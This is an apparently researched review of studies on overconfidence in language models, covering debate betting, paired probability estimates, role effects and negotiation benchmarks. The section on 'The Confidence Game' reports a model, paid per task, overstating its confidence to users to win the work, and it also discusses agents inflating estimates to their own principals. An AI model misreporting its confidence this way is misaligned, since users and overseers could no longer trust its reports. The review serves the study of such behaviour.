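When language models argued opposite sides of a debate, both usually put their own chance of winning well above 50%. This is the closest measurement of mutual optimism between models, but it dates from early 2025 and does not show how much of the overconfidence came from being given a side. Models also overrate their chances on tasks with no opponent, and the wording of a question can raise their estimates. In experiments where models read evidence in an assigned role, some favoured the person they were speaking for, some dropped a role that the facts contradicted, and some gave way too easily to the other side's arguments.

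### Estimates when no side is assigned

Researchers can check a model's estimates for consistency without knowing the right answers. One way is to ask separately how likely an event is to happen and how likely it is not to happen. The two answers should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) did this in *OptimismBench* with 16 models from eight companies, using 60 short scenarios they wrote about everyday life, study, projects, business, policy and health. In an exam scenario, for example, one question asks for the chance that a student passes, and the other asks for the chance that the student does not.

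The score, which they call Skew, compares the two answers:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

If a model gives the student a 65% chance of passing and a 45% chance of not passing, the second estimate implies a 55% chance of passing, so the model's Skew is 65 − 55, or +10 points. Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average Skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Fourteen of the 16 models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. The two pessimistic models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), although the company's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

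These labels are misleading because the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats the two answers alike. A model that gives the student a 45% chance of passing and a 65% chance of not passing also scores +10. A forecaster who gives every student a 95% chance of passing and a 5% chance of failing scores zero, however many fail. A positive Skew therefore means a model overstates the chance of whichever event the question names. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this for GPT-5.4-mini, whose estimates averaged about 57% for good outcomes and 56% for bad ones. Claude Sonnet's estimates averaged about 43% and 49%.

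A model that overstates the probability of whichever event it is asked about can create a belief gap between two parties, whereas a general tilt towards good outcomes cannot. Suppose a plaintiff asks GPT-5.4 how likely the plaintiff is to win, and the defendant asks how likely the defendant is to win. If the two answers add up to 110%, as paired answers did on average in the scenarios, the belief gap is 10 points, even though neither party told the model to take its side. If both ask about the plaintiff's chance instead, both answers are too high by the same amount and the gap disappears. The size of the effect could differ in a lawsuit, because each party would ask about an outcome it wants, while the scenarios paired a good outcome with a bad one.

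Part of the tilt comes from the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after this training. It raised the scores of all four models in Meta's Llama family by 15 to 41 points and lowered the scores of all five in Alibaba's Qwen family by 6 to 16 points. Two agents from different companies may therefore lean in different directions before anyone gives them a side.

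The bias toward the assigned side disappeared when a scenario stated the relevant frequency, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, because every model repeated the figure. This shows that models can copy a stated probability, which is easier than applying a general success rate to a case with its own complications. Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic, and asking it to correct for this, had less effect. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. However, if both estimates in each pair fell by 3.5 points, their sum would have fallen by about 7 points, which is most of the excess. They tested the warning only on this model.

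Adding a single favourable or unfavourable sentence changed the estimates much more than the warning did. A favourable sentence, such as one saying that a start-up's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points. An unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10 points. A client's instructions to an agent are likely to contain more favourable sentences than unfavourable ones. Changing "a person is considering" to "you are considering" moved the estimates of the two models tested by less than 2 points, so putting the model in someone's position had little effect when there was no opponent.

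In another test, Cho and Koshiyama gave five models a series of facts that should have moved their probability estimates steadily up or down. In 27% to 47% of cases, depending on the model, the estimates moved the wrong way. Errors like these could make two agents' estimates differ even if neither favoured its own side.

### Agents predicting their own success

When the outcome of a dispute depends on how well each side argues, an agent may overrate its side's performance as well as its evidence. Researchers can measure overconfidence about performance in programming, where automatic tests show whether the work succeeded. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success,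 either from the task alone or after reviewing the finished work.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate after a normal review | Estimate after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models overestimated their success by a wide margin, and seeing the finished work did not reliably correct this. In one case, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success because a key technical detail was hard to find. Another agent reviewed the plausible-looking solution and estimated 82%, but the solution failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewers anchored on how reasonable the work looked.

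Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad work, so looking for bugs made the model less confident but no better at telling the two apart. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for work that had failed, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Overconfidence also varied during a task. Claude's average estimate of the agent's chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, below the actual success rate of 27%. The estimate fell almost as much on tasks that failed as on those that succeeded, so the decline gave little warning of failure. The same model can therefore be overconfident at one point and too pessimistic at another, and when it makes an estimate may matter as much as which model it is.

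A preference for their own work does not explain the models' results. In a smaller comparison, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's solutions higher. GPT gave its own solutions an average chance of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's solutions 91% and its own 72%. GPT solved more of the tasks, which may partly explain why both models preferred its work, but all four averages were far too high.

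The programming results matter for negotiation mainly when each agent is estimating how persuasively its own side will argue, because the gap between their beliefs widens if both agents overestimate this.

### Debates in which both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models. The six topics came from policy motions in an international schools competition. Each model wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it privately bet between 0 and 100 that it would win and explained the bet in a note hidden from its opponent.

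Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. Before reading anything from the other side, the models bet an average of 72.9% on themselves. By the end the average had risen to 83.3%, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides bet at least 75% on themselves.

Three further versions put two copies of the same model against each other, and both were told that their opponent was equally capable. In one version each side was also shown the other's bets, and in another both were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. The table also includes the average belief gap implied by the bets (the sum of the two sides' bets, minus 100).

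| Debate | Opening bet | Closing bet | Both sides above 75% at the end | Implied belief gap, opening to closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% | 46 to 67 points |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% | 28 to 50 points |
| Identical copies, bets visible | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 27 to 48 points |
| Identical copies, told the odds were 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% | 0 to 14 points |

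Private information cannot explain these averages. Each model placed its bet after writing a speech that its opponent had not yet seen, so the two sides had slightly different information. But unbiased bets would still average 50% across debaters, because every debate has one winner and one loser. The sample also includes every debate, so it avoids the selection problem that affects studies of trials.

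The rise from the opening to the closing bet is a separate error. As debaters read the other side's case, some should grow more confident and others less, leaving the average unchanged. Yet even the models that began at 50%, as instructed, had risen 7 points by the end.

Prasad and Nguyen had no reliable way to tell which side had won. They used other models as judges, but the judges often disagreed with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts on the same debate. The judges also gave about 70% of the debates to the side opposing the motion. A debater on that side who knew this could reasonably bet 70%, but its opponent should then have bet 30%. The two sides cannot both be right that they will probably win, however unreliable the judges are.

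The bets are a slightly ambiguous measure of probability, because the models were told to think of them as dollar amounts. Someone with a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet might sensibly stake more than $60 out of $100. But 40% to 50% of the private notes contained a numerical estimate, and in debates between different models only about 9% of those estimates conflicted with the bet. Most of the models therefore seem to have used the bet as a probability.

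It is less clear how much of the belief gap came from being assigned a side. Two identical copies differed only in their side and in what they had written for it, so their opening gap of 28 points looks like bias caused by their roles. However, each copy had to estimate its own chance of winning, and many models overstate the chance of whatever event a question names. Prasad and Nguyen also suggest that models may use around 70% to mean "probably", and that training on human preferences rewards confident answers. A better test would be to ask both debaters, and a third copy that had only read the debate, for the chance that the motion wins. Any remaining difference between the debaters would come from their roles or from the speeches they had written.

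People also overrate their chances in debates. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, close to the figure for models debating identical copies. The students' estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8 for the models in the main experiment. Some students expected to lose, while most models started from a similar high estimate whatever the topic or opponent.

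Changing the instructions reduced the rise in confidence during a debate. When models had to consider why their opponent could win, their average bet rose by only 3 points, from 67% to 70%. Telling them that their opponent was highly skilled, though it was another copy of the same model, left the opening bet at about 64% and reduced the rise to 7 points.

Two other experiments found that a model's confidence often responds poorly to criticism. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. A model that kept its answer did not lose confidence when its opponent criticised it, and a model that changed its mind often became more confident. But the models were free to switch sides, and debate corrected the first speaker in 577 cases where it had been more than 90% confident in a wrong answer. An agent hired to represent a plaintiff cannot switch sides, although it can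 still lower its estimate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examined models that judged debates without taking part in them. In one condition, the accuracy of Google's Gemma fell from 61.5% to 28.4% after it read a debate, while its average confidence stayed at about 94%. In another condition, the effect depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Gemma's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 94.8% when the argument for the correct statement came first, but fell to 29.3% when it came second. So weaker models, at least, can be confidently wrong even when they are neutral and read both sides' arguments. Two agents that read the same arguments in a different order might disagree for that reason alone.

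The ten debating models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, are far behind the best models of late 2026. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and a model's size, benchmark scores or ability to reason at length, so greater capability may not remove the problem. The programming study found large errors in three models from around the beginning of 2026. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gave estimates that added up to less than 100% on the paired questions, so newer models don't necessarily overstate. The debate figures are good evidence that two models can be mutually optimistic, but they don't reliably indicate how large the gap would be between current models.

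### Does a role change how a model reads evidence?

In the human experiments, people with a role gave more weight to evidence that favoured their own side. A model's role could have a similar effect early on, when the model summarises the case documents. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The models wrote as a judge, as a lawyer for each side, and with no role. When they wrote as a defence lawyer, or as either side's lawyer in a private dispute, they included fewer of the relevant facts than when they wrote as a judge or with no role.

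The choice of facts only slightly favoured the lawyer's own side. Cho and colleagues compared the share of favourable facts that a summary included with the share of unfavourable ones. In criminal cases, defence summaries leaned towards the defendant by 1.2 or 4.1 percentage points, depending on which model scored them, and prosecution summaries leaned the same way by 0.1 or 1.9 points. Summaries written without a role leaned towards the defendant by almost 5 points, more than the defence summaries did. In private disputes, summaries for the two sides differed by about 2 points.

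Human readers saw a much clearer difference. Three people with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases. In the criminal cases, they judged all the defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of the summaries that o1 wrote as a prosecutor. This may be because the instructions told defence lawyers to argue for their client and rebut the other side, but told prosecutors to consider evidence in both directions. Since the models were following instructions, the summaries do not show that a role would change a model's own estimate of who should win. A one-sided summary could still bias a later estimate if the agent relies on it without rereading the original documents.

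Labeling one participant in a dispute as "Me" can change a model's judgment of it. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton used arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack, changing only one editor's username to "Me". With the original usernames, four models blamed the attacker in 66.7% of their judgments. This fell to 58.5% when the attacker was "Me" and rose to 70.5% when another participant was. These last two conditions, which differ by 12 points, resemble each party to a dispute giving the same model the same transcript with itself as the narrator.

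The label barely changed how often models recognised that an attack had occurred, but it changed whom they blamed, which is more a matter of judgment. When Farzi and colleagues removed the attack and left only the earlier conversation, the range in blame grew to 16.5 points. This fits the idea that a role matters most when the evidence is unclear. Part of the range may come from models choosing "Me" less often, which makes the other answers more likely, especially in conversations between two people. The four models were also small or old, and the largest difference might not appear in better ones.

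Models do not always favour themselves when they have a share in the outcome. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide goods fairly among several people, sometimes with the model as one of the recipients. All four proposed different divisions when they were recipients, in some cases keeping more for themselves and in others giving up some of their own share to benefit someone else. The experiment concerned fairness rather than predictions, but its mixed results are a reason not to assume that a model with a stake will be biased in the same way as a person.

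A model may also drop its assigned role when the facts contradict it. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) assigned models to interpret political statements charitably and gave them a fact-check of each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to this role in all 44 cases where it rated the statement as factually sound, in 18 of 35 where the statement was a matter of opinion or could not be checked, and in none of the 71 where it rated the statement as distorted. Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned to challenge the statements, sometimes instead defended one about rent control that mainstream economists support.

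The instructions helped to produce this result by telling the models to put fact-checks ahead of the role. Mistral Large kept the charitable role 67% of the time, compared with 39% for Claude. When Mistral Large failed to keep it, it usually became neutral, while Claude tended to switch to criticism. But Dietrich used Mistral Large to decide which texts were charitable, so the comparison may favour that model. The middle group of statements is the most relevant to negotiation. A model may follow the facts over its role when a dispute has an obvious answer, but disputes that reach trial tend to be closer, so the role has more room to influence the estimate.

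Role-playing can even make a model easier to persuade. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the original poster and the other had not. Eight models judged each reply twice, once in the role of the poster and once as an outside observer predicting the poster's reaction.

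All eight models accepted fewer arguments as observers than as posters. The difference was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose error rates imply that it found about 80% of the replies persuasive as the poster but only about 20% as an observer. By design, 50% of the replies were actually persuasive. Taking the role of the person who held the opinion made the models more likely to accept arguments against it, the reverse of what happened in the debates.

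Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from a habit of agreeing with the user. In the role of the poster, a model received the argument as if the user were addressing it. A negotiating agent often receives its opponent's messages in a similar way, so it could give up a strong case too readily instead of overrating a weak one. In the debates, the models' task was to win, and nobody invited them to change their minds. Whether an agent becomes stubborn or compliant may therefore depend on its instructions and on how the software presents the other side's messages, as well as on which side it represents.

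### What does a stated probability mean?

When a model puts its chance of winning at 80%, the number may be its best estimate, part of playing a confident advocate, or an attempt to influence whoever reads it. In a negotiation, an agent that acts on an inflated estimate will turn down offers it should accept. An agent that only sounds confident may still accept them, and one that bluffs may hold out for a while and then settle. In talks over a price, an agent can also misjudge how far its counterpart will move, even if it judges its own outside option correctly.

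Bluffing does not explain the debate results well. The models inflated their bets even when the opponent could not see the bets, and making them visible hardly changed the average. Role-play is harder to rule out, because the models were still acting as debaters when they placed their private bets and may have kept up a show of confidence.

But a financial incentive to sound confident can change what a model reports. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti studied an agent that earns a fee for each task a user gives it, even if it fails. Before each task, the agent reports high or low confidence, and the user decides whether to hire it or do the work without it. If the agent fails, the user may trust it less next time.

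Honest reporting is unstable in this game because the agent has a reason to exaggerate once the user takes its reports at face value. If the user believed that the agent always told the truth, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and lose none of the user's trust.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and told it the true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. Because it was given the true odds, not knowing them cannot explain the exaggeration. The model exaggerated less than the theory predicted, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would hire it and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

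The same incentives affected the model's reports on real questions, where it had to estimate its own chances. When asked directly about multiple-choice mathematics problems, the model stated an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. Inside the game, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. Its reports also became less informative. Its average confidence was 28.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it.

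Knowing that an agent exaggerates only partly solves the problem. Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed the model's reports would lose 68% of what an honest agent would have been worth. A user who knew exactly how the model reported could recover only 29% of that loss. If an agent reports "high confidence" on most hard tasks and nearly all easy ones, a sceptical user can discount the report but still cannot tell whether the task is hard or easy.

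A negotiating agent has a reason to exaggerate its estimate to the opponent, which makes exchanging estimates less useful for closing the gap between the two sides' beliefs. If the agent or its maker earns more when a dispute continues, it may also have a reason to exaggerate to its own principal. Two principals who believe their agents' inflated reports could then become mutually optimistic, even if both agents' actual estimates were accurate.

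Role-play is easier to test in a model than in a person, because a person cannot forget how they read the evidence while in a role. A researcher can give the model the same documents in a new conversation, without a role, and compare the estimates. These must be the original documents, because a summary that the model wrote as an advocate could carry the bias over. If the estimate returned to the neutral figure, that would show that the role or the earlier conversation had moved it. To learn whether the model had acted on the shifted estimate, researchers would also need to compare the offers it accepted and refused.

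## How often do negotiating language models fail to agree, and why?

Recent language models rarely fail to agree when a deal is possible and each side knows its own limit. In three benchmarks from 2026, nearly all the models reached a deal in more than 90% of such negotiations. They lost more by bargaining too long or settling on poor terms than by failing to agree, and weaker models sometimes accepted deals that cost their principals money. But each agent in these benchmarks knew what it would get if talks failed, so the two sides could not disagree about it. The high agreement rates are therefore not evidence against mutual optimism.

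### Agreement rates when a deal is possible

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built TERMS-Bench, a test in which 13 models haggled over a single price. Each model took part in 1,800 negotiations, half as the buyer and half as the seller. Its opponent was a program that followed fixed rules for making, accepting and refusing offers, and a separate language model put the program's decisions into words. The model under test knew the worst price it could accept, but not the program's limit, how urgently the program was set to seek a deal, or whether its style was conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

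In 1,200 of the negotiations the two limits overlapped, so a deal could benefit both sides. Twelve of the models agreed in 95.1% to 99.9% of these. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, agreed in only 52.2%. In the other 600 negotiations no price suited both sides. Twelve models never made a deal in these cases, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus made one.

A high agreement rate does not require much skill. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple rule that gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. It reached a deal in 99.9% of the cases where one was possible, as often as any model. But it kept only 39% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models, kept 69%.

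Agreement is about as common when both negotiators are language models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. If they did not agree within ten rounds, both got nothing. Of 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, 24 failed. The weakest third of the models failed in about 3% of their negotiations, and the strongest third never failed. All 1,440 negotiations between the strongest models of different companies also ended in agreement.

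The failure rate was a little higher in AgenticPay, a benchmark with more complicated deals. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 160 tasks involving online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals, some with several competing buyers or sellers. To make a deal, both sides had to propose an identical contract within 20 rounds. Depending on the model, between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations reached that limit without a deal.

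People failed to agree more often than this in some of the experiments on self-serving bias. In the Texas accident case, about 28% of pairs who learned their roles before reading the file did not settle. But they had to predict a judge's award, which is harder than comparing an offer with a known limit. Liang and Xu cite a 2021 experiment by Davis and Hyndman in which the task was more like the one the models faced. People bargaining over supply contracts with private information usually agreed, and without much delay. Liang and Xu also cite a 2026 study by Kirshner and colleagues, which found that models were more inclined to agree than people, making the outcomes more efficient but potentially more unequal.

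### Losses from delay and poor terms

In the main TERMS-Bench test, the two sides negotiated only over price and there was no penalty for taking longer, so value was lost only when they failed to agree. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 69% of the surplus, and most of the rest went to the other side. The models' shares therefore measure how well they bargained for themselves.

In the supply-contract study, each round of delay did reduce the value of a deal, by 10% for at least one side and by as much as 60% for the other. Liang and Xu calculated that perfectly rational negotiators would need 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. Before accounting for delay, the models achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus. After accounting for it, they lost 33.8% of the possible surplus, while the rational negotiators would have lost 3.6%.

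The larger loss depends on the assumed cost of delay. Liang and Xu call this cost a stress test, since a round between two models takes only seconds. It would be more realistic if a manager had to approve every offer, or if legal fees mounted as they did in the accident experiments. The models bargained for longer when the instructions left the cost out.

Sellers' opening offers caused part of the delay. A rational seller in this study would begin with an offer that a buyer with high demand accepts and a buyer with low demand refuses, so the answer reveals which kind of buyer it faces. The models instead opened with an average of 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between the expected demand of 40 units in a weak market and 80 in a strong one. The response to such an offer reveals less about the buyer, which leads to more haggling.

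Liang and Xu had the agents' written reasoning classified turn by turn, and found that buyers with high demand posed as buyers with low demand in about 14% of their turns. Buyers with low demand had no reason to pretend, and tried to make their position clear in about 65% of their turns. Theories of private information predict this kind of delay. Mutual optimism did not contribute to it, because both sides knew that failure would leave them with nothing.

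An agent may sometimes benefit from delaying agreement. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 2.46 rounds on average and the seller earned $931. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, the talks lasted 2.03 rounds and the seller earned $680. The stronger model seems to have gained by holding out. Across all nine models, the strongest third also took more rounds than the weakest third (3.25 against 2.75), so better models may not bargain faster. However, giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason before each offer shortened its negotiations.

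Poor terms caused the largest losses in AgenticPay. Agreed contracts achieved only 57% to 67% of the possible joint surplus, depending on the model, yet an agreement rate would count them all as successes.

These losses were possible because terms other than price can create value. Suppose a two-year lease is worth an extra $50 a month to a landlord, while the longer commitment costs the tenant the equivalent of $20 a month. A two-year lease with the rent cut by $35 a month makes each of them $15 a month better off. Agents that argue only about the rent will miss this deal. In the benchmark, each side knew how much it valued every term but not how much the other side did. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the best possible total more often than any other model, but in only about a fifth of its agreements.

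### Do wrong beliefs cause the losses?

An agent that misjudges the other side's limit may hold out for a price it can never get. This error differs from mutual optimism. TERMS-Bench measures it, because the agents have to estimate the program's hidden limit, urgency and style as they bargain.

The accuracy of these estimates did not explain which models failed to agree. The models' combined error scores ranged from 0.212 to 0.271 (zero is perfect). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst score, 0.271, but agreed in 99.7% of the cases where a deal was possible, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.251 and agreed in 52.2%. Models with more accurate estimates did not get better prices either. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the most accurate but came ninth of 13 in the share of the surplus it kept.

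Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of beliefs directly, by giving agents the right answers and measuring how much more they earned. Since they had written the program's rules, they could calculate what a perfect reasoner would believe after each offer. They compared average earnings under four conditions:

1. The agent forms its own beliefs from the offers and messages.
2. The agent also receives a summary of the correct probabilities each round, such as the likely range of the program's limit and the chance that its style is aggressive.
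3. The agent learns the program's actual limit, urgency and style.
4. A calculated strategy replaces the language model. It uses the correct probabilities and knows the program's rules.

Each model falls short of the calculated strategy, which serves as the standard. Any improvement when a model is given the correct probabilities measures how much of that shortfall came from poor inference. Any further improvement when it is told the actual traits measures the loss from uncertainty that even a perfect reasoner would face. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to poor use of information.

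| Model | Poor inference | Remaining uncertainty | Poor use of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Giving the models correct probabilities closed less than a fifth of the shortfall for each of the four, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with them. Even telling GPT-4o-mini everything about its opponent barely helped, so its many failures to agree had little to do with wrong beliefs about the other side.

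The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 look odd because the calculated strategy never learns the program's actual traits. An agent that learns them has an advantage, which Opus 4.7 used to beat the standard. This makes the last two columns hard to interpret separately. Comparing the calculated strategy with an agent that has the same probabilities is more informative. In that comparison, 99% of the shortfall remains for Opus 4.7 and 82% for both Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. These models had good information about the opponent, but their offers were not as good as their information. Part of the shortfall is excusable, because the calculated strategy also knew exactly how the program would react to any offer, which no real negotiator could know.

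The correct probabilities may also have been of limited use. Zhang and colleagues point out that some versions of the program reacted mainly to the agent's own recent offers, so knowing the program's fixed traits helped less. A model may also not know how to act on a probability. A seller who learns that a buyer's limit is probably between $500 and $700 still has to decide whether to ask for $550 or $650.

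For every model except possibly GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the agents' beliefs stayed flat or rose over ten rounds of bargaining, mostly because of mistakes about the program's style. Each offer and refusal should have made the estimates more accurate. If the averages for later rounds cover only the negotiations still in progress, those could be harder cases, which would explain part of the rise. But an agent that learns little from refusals could stay too optimistic until the talks fail.

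The models also handled the program's wording badly. The bargaining rules were the same throughout, but the wording gave real clues to the program's style in some negotiations and was neutral in others. Every model kept less of the surplus when it had the clues, by 1 to 6 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear for only nine of the 13 models. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the agents to concede too much. The effect was smaller in a second version of the test, which used real Amazon products and gave each agent a public reference price.

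AgenticPay provides some evidence that thinking about the other side helps. Before each message, its agents wrote a private note estimating the opponent's limit, identifying its tactic and planning a reply. When Liu and colleagues removed this step for one model, its score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 out of 100 in negotiations between one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. The planning may have helped more than the estimate did, so this result does not necessarily contradict TERMS-Bench.

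### Instructions and real goods

How often an agent agrees also depends on what its principal tells it to do. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that bargained with each other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the instructions. An early version of the study covered about 120,000 negotiations, and Liang and Xu give a later total of 182,812.

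Agents with warmer instructions, which emphasised friendliness and empathy, reached deals significantly more often but got less from the deals they made. In the lease and job negotiations, the extra deals outweighed the worse terms, so warm agents earned more overall. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. Still, the results suggest that agreement rates depend on the instructions as well as the model. GPT-4o-mini's 52.2% agreement rate in TERMS-Bench came from one standard set of instructions and might have been different with another. A principal who demands toughness could cause an impasse even if neither agent is mistaken about anything.

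Instructions mattered less in an experiment with real belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods. Some employees had asked their agents to bargain hard, while others had asked them to be friendly. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had named in their interviews.

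The two results may differ because the employees were trading cheap items with colleagues, while people in the competition were trying to win prizes. The employees' agents also had to weigh their instructions against everything else the employees had said in their interviews. An agreement rate can't be calculated for Project Deal because the agents listed more than 500 items, and many of the unsold ones may have had no buyer willing to pay what the owner wanted.

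### Agreeing too readily

An agent can also fail its principal by accepting a deal it should refuse. In the supply-contract study, agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose money. The strongest third of the models always followed this rule, and the middle third broke it in 0.6% of negotiations. In the weakest third, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, neither of which reasons at length before answering, and 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does.

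In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from selling the goods. In the study, for example, goods sell for $60 each and a buyer in a weak market expects to sell about 40, so an order of 60 units will bring in about $2,400. An agent that counts all 60 units as sold expects $3,600, so it might agree to pay $2,700 and lose about $300. The seller's calculation was simpler, since it only had to check that the payment covered its costs.

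An agent that overrates a deal may accept bad terms, whereas one that overrates its outside option, such as a trial, may refuse good ones. The same model can make both mistakes. In a commercial version of TERMS-Bench, where agents traded goods for profit over 192 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of negotiations, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money. Zhang and colleagues calculated that it missed 80% of the available profit. Making such an agent more agreeable would reduce how often it walks away but could lead it to accept more loss-making deals.

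Stronger models can still give away too much within the settlement range. Models bargaining over supply contracts tended to split the surplus more evenly than their positions justified. When delay was much more expensive for the buyer, a rational buyer would have received about 13% of the surplus, but model buyers received 40%. When delay was much more expensive for the seller, model buyers received 71% instead of 91%. A preference for even splits makes agreement easier, but a principal in a strong position gets less. Some models also did poorly in one role. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max sold to the strongest models of other companies, it always reached a deal but kept only 27% of the surplus on average.

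A principal may not notice that an agent has conceded too much. In two of the four parallel runs of Project Deal, Anthropic randomly gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, to the same buyer. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and the median price was $12. Yet people rated both models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one run and Opus in the other preferred the results of the Haiku run. Failed negotiations are easier to see than bad prices, so a company that judges its agents by complaints or agreement rates might push them to concede too much.

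Models do refuse some offers, however. Liu and colleagues had a scripted buyer offer a seller the full asking price but add an extreme condition in the text, such as a right to a refund for the next hundred years. Both models tested consistently refused. This finding and the near-perfect results in TERMS-Bench when no deal was possible suggest that models can protect their principals well when a term is obviously unreasonable or they have a clear limit. It is harder for them to do so when an offer is plausible but worse than the principal could have got.

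### Why fixed limits hide mutual optimism

Most of these tests gave each agent a fixed reservation value, or enough information to calculate one. The instructions in TERMS-Bench and AgenticPay stated this value, and those in the supply-contract study stated that failing to agree was worth nothing. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes another test whose instructions stated each agent's private valuation. An agent in these tests can misjudge its opponent or miscalculate the value of a contract, but it has no reason to disagree with the other side about what will happen if the talks fail.

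In a lawsuit, each agent would have to work out its own limit from the evidence. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000, a trial would cost each side $10,000 and the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 50%. A typical benchmark would give the plaintiff's agent a minimum of $40,000 and the defendant's agent a maximum of $60,000, and recent models would almost certainly settle. Now suppose the agents receive the case file instead, and the plaintiff's agent puts the chance of winning at 65% while the defendant's agent puts it at 35%. The plaintiff's agent will then want at least $55,000 and the defendant's agent will pay at most $45,000. No settlement is acceptable to both, even though the agents negotiate as well as before.

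In TERMS-Bench, the models almost never agree when their limits don't overlap. If the limits fail to overlap only because the agents have overrated their chances, sticking to them will still produce an impasse, so an agent's firmness protects its principal only if its limit is right.

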